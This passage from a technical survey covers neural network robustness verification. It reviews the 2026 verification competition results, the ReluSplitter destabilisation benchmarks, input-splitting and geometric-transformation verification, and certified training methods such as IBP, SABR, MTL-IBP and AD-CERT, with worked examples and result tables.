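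According to Albarghouthi, constraint-based methods had scaled to networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs by 2021. More recently, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, group images that switch similar neurons on and off, and verify each group jointly from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, their tool, BaVerLy, removes the image most likely to be non-robust and tries again with the rest. BaVerLy is complete and was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying the images one by one. Large groups are counterproductive because joining the regions makes more neurons unstable.

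### Working tools in the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition runs complete tools on the same tasks. The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks from 24 benchmarks. The table shows the results reported by Ladner and colleagues for the four tools that settled the most tasks and for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline.

| Tool | What it combines | Proved | Counterexamples | Total |
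|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised linear bounds, splitting, cutting planes, integer programming | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming, splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Several kinds of zonotope, splitting of inputs or neurons | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | Linear bounds, clause learning, linear programming | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
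| SuperSimple | Linear bounds with optimised slopes, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

Vibecheck is a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

We cannot infer from this ranking whether convex or symbolic techniques are better, because all five tools use both. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute their bounds with the same software library and differ mainly in how they search. PyRAT's lead over NeuralSAT comes entirely from counterexamples, since NeuralSAT proved 53 more properties than PyRAT.

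SuperSimple is more informative, because it shares that library too. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are still too loose. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The shortfall in proofs varies widely between benchmarks. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was hardly needed. On ACAS Xu the figures were 54 and 139, and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they were 0 and 127.

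Some of this gap arises because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out every image that plain CROWN can prove. SuperSimple also proved nothing on several other benchmarks, where it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the bounds. On the 12 benchmarks where it proved at least one property, it proved 544 in total, or 42 per cent of α,β-CROWN's 1,308. Neuron splitting does not explain all of that difference, since α,β-CROWN can also split the input region, add cutting planes and call an integer solver.

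Hardware, coverage and tuning also affect the comparison. Teams chose among cloud machines of equal cost. The top four all chose one with a graphics processor, while SuperSimple ran on ordinary processors. Kaulen and colleagues record that PyRAT also ran on ordinary processors in 2025, so its results in the two years are not directly comparable. Bright, a branch-and-bound tool, entered only 11 benchmarks, which limits its total of 2,048 however good its method is. Teams also set their own tools' parameters. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, while NNV's developers choose an approach for each benchmark with their star-set tool.

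Splitting still leaves some tasks unresolved. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks from six networks trained for provable robustness, including the two CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, 5 per cent timed out overall, and as many as 14.3 per cent on one network. One benchmark tests radii from 1 to 15 on traffic-sign classifiers whose internal values are mostly restricted to ±1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

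### Making stable neurons unstable on purpose

Raising the radius makes more neurons unstable, but it also enlarges the region and can make the property false. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) separates these effects with ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable neurons without changing the region or the network's function, so whether the property holds does not change.

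In their example, a stable neuron has an input z between 3 and 7. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

a = max(0, z − 4.5), b = max(0, 4.5 − z), and output = max(0, a − b + 4.5).

Since a − b always equals z − 4.5, the output is still z. But a and b are both unstable, so the example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, and 16 possible patterns instead of 4. The bounds also loosen. The original neuron added no error, but at z = 4.5, where a and b should both be 0, the triangle relaxation allows either to reach 0.94, so the relaxed output can be wrong by up to 0.94 in either direction.

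The new networks are also larger, which alone could slow a verifier, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each network with the same added neurons but with settings that do not destabilise them. They started from tasks that the verifiers could solve quickly and allowed three times the original time limit for the altered versions. The table shows how much more ReluSplitter slowed each verifier than the control did, as a multiple of the original running time, giving means with medians in brackets.

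| Verifier | ACAS Xu, 156 tasks | MNIST, 41 tasks | CIFAR-10 convolutional, 86 tasks | CIFAR-10 residual, 67 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.06 (0.02) | 11.54 (0.02) | 1.86 (0.79) | 3.17 (0.00) |
| NeuralSAT | 0.72 (0.09) | 5.28 (0.25) | 8.72 (1.49) | 3.87 (0.68) |
| Marabou | 1.59 (0.32) | 5.82 (0.73) | – | – |
| nnenum, a star-set tool | 0.31 (0.04) | 5.91 (3.01) | – | – |

A value of 5.28 means that instability added more than five times the original running time. The means are high because a few tasks became much harder. The medians are mostly low, which Li and Nguyen attribute to trivial tasks that spend nearly all their running time on start-up. Timeouts also hide part of the effect, since a task that hits the limit could have taken far longer. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 altered CIFAR-10 tasks that had timed out, allowing 20 minutes for each, only 7 were solved.

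The control is good but imperfect, because ReluSplitter also rescales weights at random, which can loosen some bounds by itself. α,β-CROWN timed out on some control versions of the residual networks even though it quickly solved both the original and destabilised versions, so its result in that column is hard to interpret.

On MNIST, all four verifiers solved every original task. After destabilisation, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, while nnenum timed out on 1, α,β-CROWN on 3 and Marabou on 13. The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter tasks on a mixture of original and altered networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120, proving 96 properties each. NeuralSAT proved 84, PyRAT 70, and SuperSimple, which does no splitting, 28.

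## Does it matter how many inputs change?

The difficulty of verification depends on both the radius and the number of inputs that vary. In NeuroDiff's tests, the radius was 127.5 when 18 pixels could change and as little as 3 when all 784 could. Yet if every weight has size w, the maximum width of a first-layer neuron's range is almost the same, at 4,590w for the 18 pixels and 4,704w for all 784 with a radius of 3.

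The two regions differ far more in how well a verifier can split them. Halving each of n varying inputs once gives 2^n pieces, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, about 262,000 for 18 pixels and more than 10^236 for 784. A verifier need not halve every input, but halving one helps less when many vary. With equal weights, it narrows a first-layer neuron's range by 10 per cent when five inputs vary and by 0.06 per cent when 784 do.

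### Splitting the input region

When ReluVal's bounds are too loose, it splits the range of one input in half and computes bounds for each half separately, repeating this as needed. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the overestimation shrinks as the pieces get smaller because there is a limit to how fast a network's output can change with its input, but the method becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Neurify, from the same group, therefore splits neurons instead.

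Where input splitting is practical, it works with any bounding method without modification, because the verifier only has to change the bounds on the inputs. It also works with any activation function, whereas splitting neurons into cases cannot give complete verification for smooth functions such as sigmoid, according to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023).

It matters which input is cut. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural controllers, describes two common rules. The simpler one cuts the input with the widest range. The other first weights each range's width by the input's coefficient in the current linear bound. Suppose that bound contains 0.1x₁ + 4x₂, with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]. The first rule cuts x₁, which can move the bound by only 0.1 in either direction, while the second cuts x₂, which can move it by 2. ReluVal similarly uses the network's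 gradient to estimate each input's influence.

A verifier can also try splitting on every input before choosing one, as in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). It computes a quick lower bound for both halves of each split and keeps the split whose smaller bound is highest. Each choice takes ten bounds for five inputs and 1,568 for 784.

### Cutting along a neuron's boundary

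All these cuts are parallel to the axes, but some properties need a slanted one. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) illustrates this with the earlier example, the network x + max(0, y − x), which computes the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1. Relaxing its ReLU gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1.

Repeatedly halving the input ranges never proves a limit of 1. After k halvings of both ranges, the piece in the corner at (1, 1) is a square with sides of 2^−k. The ReLU is still unstable on this square, and the upper bound is 1 + 2^−(k+1). Ten halvings lower the bound to about 1.0005, which would prove a limit of 1.001.

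A single cut along y = x is enough. On one side the output is y, on the other it is x, and neither exceeds 1. This is the same division that neuron splitting makes, but Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, carries it out on the inputs:

1. It picks an unstable neuron and takes the linear equations that bound the neuron's value.
2. It cuts the region where these equations equal zero. In the first layer, the two equations coincide and give two pieces. Deeper in the network they can differ, which leaves a third piece where the neuron may still be unstable.
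3. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses small linear programs over the inputs to find a box around each piece.
4. It bounds the network over the new box, then again in the old coordinates, keeping what it has learnt about each neuron.

In the example, the first pass gives a bound of 1.5 again because the rotated box extends beyond the original square. But the tool has now established that the neuron is on, so the second pass in step 4 gives the exact bound of 1.

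Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut analysed fewer pieces in 93.5 per cent of the tasks. It proved the property with 64 pieces in one task where ReluVal needed 33,000, and with 17,532 in another where ReluVal needed 621,592. But it was faster in only 11.6 per cent of the tasks, because solving its linear programs takes time. DCut also uses Neurify's tighter linear bounds on each ReLU, which the original ReluVal lacks, so the cuts may not be the only reason it needed fewer pieces.

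### When one variable moves every pixel

A change to many pixels can still have few dimensions. If a photograph gets brighter, every pixel rises by the same amount, and that amount is the only variable. Neurify checks a network against such changes by bisecting all the pixel ranges at once, which gives two pieces instead of the 2^784 that would come from bisecting each of 784 pixels separately.

Rotations, shifts and changes of scale also have few variables, but they can move parts of the image to positions between pixels. To find a pixel's new value, the verifier applies the inverse transformation to the pixel's position and interpolates between the four original pixels around that point. The new value is a function of the angle, distance or scale factor, and the verifier has to bound it over the allowed range.

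When a row of black pixels (value 0) with one white pixel (value 1) is shifted right by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1, the white pixel becomes 1 − t and its right-hand neighbour becomes t, so the two always sum to 1. If the verifier gives each pixel a separate interval, the dependency problem also arises in the input itself, because the intervals allow both pixels to be 0 or both to be 1, and the sum could be anything from 0 to 2. If the verifier keeps t as a symbol, it gets a sum of exactly 1.

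If t can reach 2, the neighbour's value rises to 1 and then falls back to 0. One lower and one upper straight line cannot enclose this tent-shaped function more tightly than the interval [0, 1] does. Using two upper lines, t and 2 − t, halves the enclosed area. Splitting the range at t = 1 removes the error entirely, because the function is linear on each side.

Real pixel curves are less regular, so tools sample them. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier tool, DeepG, finds a lower line for each pixel. DeepG computes the pixel's value at sample angles and fits the line that stays below those values with the smallest average gap. The curve could still dip below the line between samples, so DeepG bounds how fast the gap can change and lowers the line accordingly. If the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree, checking only the midpoint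 of a 3-degree range leaves an uncertainty of 0.3. Checking the midpoints of 30 equal subranges reduces this to 0.01.

The bounds therefore have two sources of error before the network's first layer. The lines do not follow the curve, and the correction moves them further from it. Each pixel can also vary within its own slack independently of the others, so the enclosure contains images that no rotation produces.

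### The piecewise-linear study of 2024

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, measured the effect of adding a second line on each side. They tested 50 MNIST images on three networks, allowed 30 minutes per task, and used the same exact solver, VENUS, for both kinds of enclosure. The table gives percentages of images for eight of their twelve settings.

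| Network and transformation | Proved, one line | Proved, two lines | Counterexample, one line | Counterexample, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, rotation by 5° | 26 | 28 | 74 | 72 |
| 2 layers, shear of 0.2 | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| 6 layers, rotation by 15° | 0 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 6 layers, shear of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 68 |
| Convolutional, rotation by 10° | 20 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Convolutional, shear of 0.2 | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
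| Convolutional, scaling by 1.3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Convolutional, shift of 0.15 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the second line more than doubled the number of proofs on the convolutional network. Some of the counterexamples found with single lines cannot be genuine, though. For the two-layer network under shear, the solver found counterexamples for 80 per cent of the images with single lines but proved 26 per cent robust with paired lines, so at least three images are in both groups. For those images, the solver presumably found pixel values that fit the looser single-line enclosure but that no shear produces.

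Batten and colleagues also split a 30-degree rotation into ten 3-degree pieces on a larger convolutional network. They proved 92.9 per cent of MNIST images robust with two lines and 90.8 per cent with one, compared with 87.8 per cent for DeepG. For CIFAR-10 images under a 2-degree rotation combined with a 2 per cent shear, they proved 66.0 per cent robust with two lines and 65.0 per cent with one, compared with 54.2 per cent for DeepG. The curves are nearly straight over such small pieces, so the second line adds little, and most of the gain over DeepG comes from the stronger solver.

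Batten and colleagues preferred extra lines to splitting because every piece needs another run of the verifier. That argument depends on how long a run takes. Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's linear programs and step-by-step search with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. Their tool, Super-DeepG, is up to 526 times faster, and they consider using more pieces a very effective way to gain precision.

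### Camera positions and learned changes

Moving a camera changes perspective, which rotation, shear and scaling cannot reproduce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) expresses each pixel's value as a function of the camera's position and orientation for flat scenes such as road signs and runways. If the camera turns sideways by an angle a, the pixel at the centre of the new image comes from a point f·tan(a) pixels from the centre of the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 50, a one-degree turn gives a distance of 0.87 pixels. Durand and colleagues extend the piecewise-linear method to these functions and report up to 89 per cent less running time and 7 per cent tighter bounds than the earlier version. They assume that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves.

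Some tools instead encode the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, with the angle or distance as the input. Existing verifiers can then handle the whole problem, but they relax every cosine, product and interpolation separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes the resulting bounds as often loose or uninformative.

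Snow and fog have no such formula. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a generator network that turns an image and a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a changed image. They attach the generator to the classifier and verify the combined network over a ball of latent codes. The generator usually ends in sigmoid functions, which add relaxation error. When this error produces a false counterexample, their method tightens the enclosure around that point and tries again.

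Geometric enclosures include impossible images, which can make a true property unprovable. A generator can leave out possible images, which is more dangerous because the proof succeeds without covering them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced a partial check that measures how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. This check cannot detect conditions missing from the training images.

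### Few inputs and many in the 2026 competition

The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe have from 2 to 150,528 varying inputs. The last column of the table excludes SobolBox, whose proofs rely on sampling.

| Benchmark | What varies | Tasks | Most settled by one tool | Tools that settled that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL, synthetic networks | 2 inputs, each from −2 to 2 | 32 | 32 | 4 |
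| cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 state variables over their whole range | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 2 state variables and 2 latent variables | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 inputs | 186 | 186 | 3 |
| Collins-RUL, life of aircraft parts | 2 to 16 inputs, by 5 to 40 per cent, in the robustness tasks | 62 | 62 | 7 |
| LSNC-ReLU, quadrotor stability | The quadrotor's state | 80 | 80 | 2 |
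| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 5,376 pixel values, from one camera movement | 100 | 99 | 3 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 1 to 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The tools settled every low-dimensional benchmark in the table, including some that cover a controller's entire state space. Splitting helps a lot on these benchmarks. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, settled 15 of the 60 taxiing tasks, while eight other tools settled all of them. The tools can also handle some generators. In another benchmark, a generator shears handwritten digits before a classifier labels them, and six tools settled all 72 tasks.

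A task with few inputs can still be hard. In the quadrotor benchmark, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties, and each proved 68.

In MetaRoom, the encoding loses the fact that only one variable changes. The camera moves along or turns about a single axis, and that movement determines the whole image, but the competition's version gives the tools only a lower and an upper bound for each of the 5,376 pixel values. The tools therefore receive an ordinary box and cannot split the camera's range of movement. This may be why the movements are so small, around 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six, but a robot's camera moves far more than a hundredth of a millimetre in use.

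### Comparing two regions fairly

To isolate the effect of the radius, a comparison has to use the same network, starting images and set of varying inputs, on the same scale. To isolate the effect of the number of inputs, it has to keep each input's range fixed and choose the inputs by a stated rule, because a network can depend heavily on some pixels and hardly at all on others.

Volume is a poor substitute for either measure. Increasing the radius 1.5-fold multiplied the volume of NeuroDiff's 784-pixel box by about 10^138, but it would multiply the volume of a five-input box by only 7.6. The range of every first-layer neuron widens by the same factor in both cases.

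For geometric changes, the comparison must also fix how the input region is encoded. A 10-degree rotation could be encoded as one angle variable with two linear bounds per pixel, as ten separate 1-degree problems, or as an independent range of values for each pixel, which ignores that all the pixels depend on the same angle. Each tool must get the same total time for the whole rotation, even if it is split into smaller problems, and a counterexample should count only if some angle in the range produces that image.

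## Can a network be trained to stay verifiable under larger perturbations?

Training can make a network far easier to verify, but it lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained one CIFAR-10 architecture in two ways for a radius of 2/255. When the network was trained on attacks, a verifier proved none of the first 10 images robust within 1,000 seconds each. With certified training, the verifier proved 65 per cent of the test set robust, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 89 to 79 per cent. With certified training at 8/255, the verifier proved only 36 per cent robust, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 74 to 54 per cent.

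### A loss computed from bounds

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. A robust network must have a low loss everywhere in the input box, so robust training tries to reduce the worst-case loss, the largest loss of any input in the box. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it.

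Adversarial training runs an attack and trains on the input it finds, whose loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses an upper bound instead, which it gets by computing a lower bound on the margin and substituting it for m in the loss. With two classes, a certified loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the margin bound is positive, so the training example is provably robust.

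In the earlier two-neuron network at r = 0.75, the margin is 2.1 at the unperturbed input and 0.6 at the worst input, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.4. The ordinary loss is therefore 0.12, the true worst-case loss 0.44 and the interval loss 0.91.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training uses the interval loss. Interval bounds prove very little about ordinary networks, but training can change the weights until the bounds are tight enough for verification. For example, a network that computes 3x − x has interval bounds twice as wide as its true range. If training replaces the weights 3 and −1 with 2 and 0, the function stays the same and the interval bounds become exact. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that networks do adapt in this way, given a suitable loss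 and schedule, and that the results beat those of more sophisticated methods.

The schedule matters because an untrained network can widen the intervals at every layer, which makes the loss at the full radius nearly useless as a guide. Training therefore starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually to the target, a phase called ramp-up. In early versions, ramp-up took hundreds of passes through the training data. The loss changed over the same period:

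(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × certified loss,

with κ rising from 0 to 0.5 or 1. A 2021 method shortened the ramp-up with better starting weights and removed the gradual change in κ. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that removing it was a mistake. Their best IBP networks spent more time on the ordinary loss than earlier work had allowed.

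### The puzzle of loose bounds

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with tighter bounds gave worse networks, even though tighter bounds prove more about a given network. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how much it could prove about one ordinary MNIST network over a range of radii, then trained new networks with it. The last two columns give certified accuracy in per cent.

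| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Loss has jumps | Loss is highly sensitive | MNIST, r = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| ReluVal's symbolic intervals | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN with interval bounds on hidden neurons | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2 | Out of memory |

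The cause must lie in the search for good weights. ReluVal's symbolic intervals are never looser than plain intervals, so they certify any given network at least as often, and a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with them. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to two properties of the loss that make gradient descent, the usual search method, work poorly.

CROWN's area rule can make a bound jump when a weight changes only slightly. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let a network with one adjustable weight w output max(0, x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. When w is negative, the rule sets the lower line to 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. When w is positive, it sets the line to x + w, which gives a bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, which does not reflect the drop. Interval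 arithmetic gives 1 throughout. DeepZ's bounds never jump either, because its two parallel lines merge into the exact function as a neuron becomes stable.

**Sensitivity.** Suppose training shifts the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN instead use the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and each further layer multiplies and adds such ratios. With three weight layers of 100 neurons, the resulting polynomials can reach degree 60,000 in the worst case. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

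Jovanović and colleagues observed both problems in real MNIST networks. They also tested the effect of jumps directly by widening the interval bounds before every ReLU. Widening them smoothly by 1 gave a certified accuracy of 80.0 per cent. A sawtooth widening, which loosens the bounds less on average but adds jumps, gave 81.8 per cent with few jumps and 57.0 per cent with a thousand times as many. Frequent jumps evidently badly harm training, but a few do less harm than looser bounds.

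The two properties don't predict the whole ranking. CROWN with interval bounds on hidden neurons has both problems, yet on CIFAR-10 it did better than ReluVal's intervals and DeepZ, which each have only one. Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to remove one problem at a time, but the changes often made another property worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat intervals.

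Sungyoon Lee and colleagues proposed an earlier explanation in 2021, based on the smoothness of the loss. Jovanović and colleagues object that this theory assumes a continuous loss, so it does not apply to most of the relaxations in the table.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and roughness in the loss cause the problem, removing them should improve training with tight relaxations. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, and proved that the averaged loss is continuous and has shallower local minima.

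The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for a small convolutional network. The same complete verifier checked every network, so a weak verifier cannot explain the differences.

| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary training | DeepPoly, ordinary training | Intervals, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
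| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With ordinary training, intervals beat DeepPoly at every radius, and by more at the larger ones. Smoothing reverses this at every radius, which supports the explanation. But at the larger radii DeepPoly's lead is under half a point, and ordinary interval training is still the best of the four combinations.

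This form of smoothing only evaluates the loss at randomly changed weights, so it needs a lot of computation and gives crude gradients. Balauca and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at those weights, which is up to 40 times faster. Averaged gradients contain no information about the size of a jump, yet this method raised DeepPoly's result at 2/255 further, to 41.1 per cent. Jumps may therefore matter less than the roughness between them, although better gradients could also explain the gain.

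On a larger network, DeepPoly training beat interval training at 2/255 even without smoothing, by 53.2 per cent to 45.4, and smoothing raised DeepPoly to 54.9. At 8/255, interval training still did better, reaching 29.1 per cent against 25.3 for smoothed DeepPoly training. Smoothed DeepPoly training overtook it, at 29.3 per cent, only when it started from the interval-trained weights.

Interval training's advantage at large radii therefore seems to have some cause besides a rough loss. Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large radius leaves so many unstable neurons that the network needs strong regularisation (pressure towards simpler behaviour) before any verifier can handle it. Interval training regularises the network more strongly than DeepPoly training does.

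### Mixing attacks with intervals

Training a network on interval bounds alone lowers its accuracy. Most recent methods limit this effect by combining the bounds, which overestimate the worst-case loss, with an adversarial attack, which underestimates it.

SABR (2023) trains a network by running interval arithmetic over a small box inside the full perturbation box of radius r. It takes an input found by an adversarial attack and moves it just far enough towards the original for a box of radius λr around it to fit inside the full box. With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is interval bound propagation (IBP) training. The small box may miss the true worst case, so the training loss is not always an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the full box.

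MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MTL-IBP together with CC-IBP, which mixes the margins before computing the loss. We can compare the methods on the two-neuron network at r = 0.75 when the attack finds the worst input, (0.75, −0.75).

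| Training loss | Margin it uses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.2 | 0.6 and −0.4, as separate losses | 0.53 |
| SABR, λ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Interval | −0.4 | 0.91 |

De Palma and colleagues argue that being able to move smoothly between the two extremes matters more than the exact formula. They also found that settings that approximate the true worst-case loss more closely do not necessarily train better networks.

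The best weight depends on how hard the final verification is. A small α leaves a network that is hard to verify even with a complete verifier, and a large α reduces accuracy. On TinyImageNet with perturbations of 1/255, Melis and colleagues lowered the weight of the interval loss in a similar mixture from 0.05 to 0.0005. As the weight fell, accuracy on unperturbed images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

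A larger radius makes verification harder, so it should require more weight on interval bounds during training. Kaulen and colleagues found this pattern in CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds on the output with CROWN bounds rather than with an adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best networks kept a high weight on the CROWN bounds until the end of ramp-up. At 8/255, that weight had to end near zero, so training relied almost entirely on interval bounds by then.

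### Accuracy at 2/255 and 8/255

The table gives recent CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The first four rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched for good training settings for each method. They list two networks per method and radius, and the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy. The last two rows come from Melis and colleagues, who developed AD-CERT and report SortNet's results from earlier work.

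| Method | Unperturbed, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unperturbed, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 | 60.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, training with both attacks and intervals raises certified accuracy by more than eight points over plain IBP, and ordinary accuracy by about ten. At 8/255, it adds almost no certified accuracy and only three or four points of ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since IBP training began.

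AD-CERT replaces the adversarial term in MTL-IBP with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the original. AD-CERT's lead at 8/255 is small, and a second run with the same settings certified 35.6 per cent instead of 35.8.

Comparing the students with their teachers, which have the same architecture, shows how much certified training reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The teachers had already lost some accuracy to adversarial training, so the reduction relative to ordinary training is even larger.

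| CIFAR-10 network | Unperturbed | Survives attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | About 0 |
| AD-CERT student, 2/255 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | About 0 |
| AD-CERT student, 8/255 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The "about 0" figure for each teacher is based on 10 images. A true rate of 20 per cent could plausibly produce no proofs in 10 attempts, but even at that rate the gap to the students would be large.

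Training settings matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark with less thorough tuning reported 67.6 per cent ordinary and 57.1 per cent certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, well below the table's figures. The table's first four rows are somewhat optimistic, however, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing settings on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

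SortNet has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 because of its architecture. It replaces ReLU layers with operations whose output cannot change by more than their input does, which limits the effect of any perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with such built-in limits, reports that adding artificially generated training images also raised certified accuracy, by up to eight points.

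### Training with zonotopes

Set-based training, the symbolic counterpart of IBP, passes a zonotope through the network. DiffAI did this in 2018, but used the zonotope only to find a tighter worst case. That approach did clearly worse than intervals on both datasets in the earlier table (the DeepZ row).

In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) compute a gradient for every output in the zonotope that encloses the network's possible outputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes only one gradient, from the worst-case output, so training can either shift the whole output range or narrow it. The set-based gradients can all point towards the zonotope's centre, which shrinks the range directly. The loss depends on the zonotope's position, for accuracy, and on its size, for robustness.

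They report performance competitive with leading robust training methods. Unlike SABR, they aim to train networks that a fast verifier can handle without splitting. A fair comparison must use the same verifier and time limit for both kinds of network, because a complete verifier can make up for looser bounds on a SABR network.

Set-based training can sometimes replace verification. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a network whose output separates a system's unsafe states from all the states it can reach. The network must be positive on every unsafe state, so the loss penalises the zonotope's lower bound there until it is above zero. Two similar terms cover the starting states and the boundary between safe and unsafe. When the total loss reaches zero, the bounds prove that the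 system is safe. This works because training covers the entire region the property concerns. An image classifier with zero certified loss on its training images would still need separate proofs for new ones.

### What this means for comparing verifiers

How well a verifier appears to perform, and how much exact solving appears to help, depend heavily on how the test network was trained. In the earlier experiments by Salman and colleagues, an exact solver proved far more images robust than linear programs did on a network trained on adversarial examples, but only a few more on one trained with a convex relaxation.

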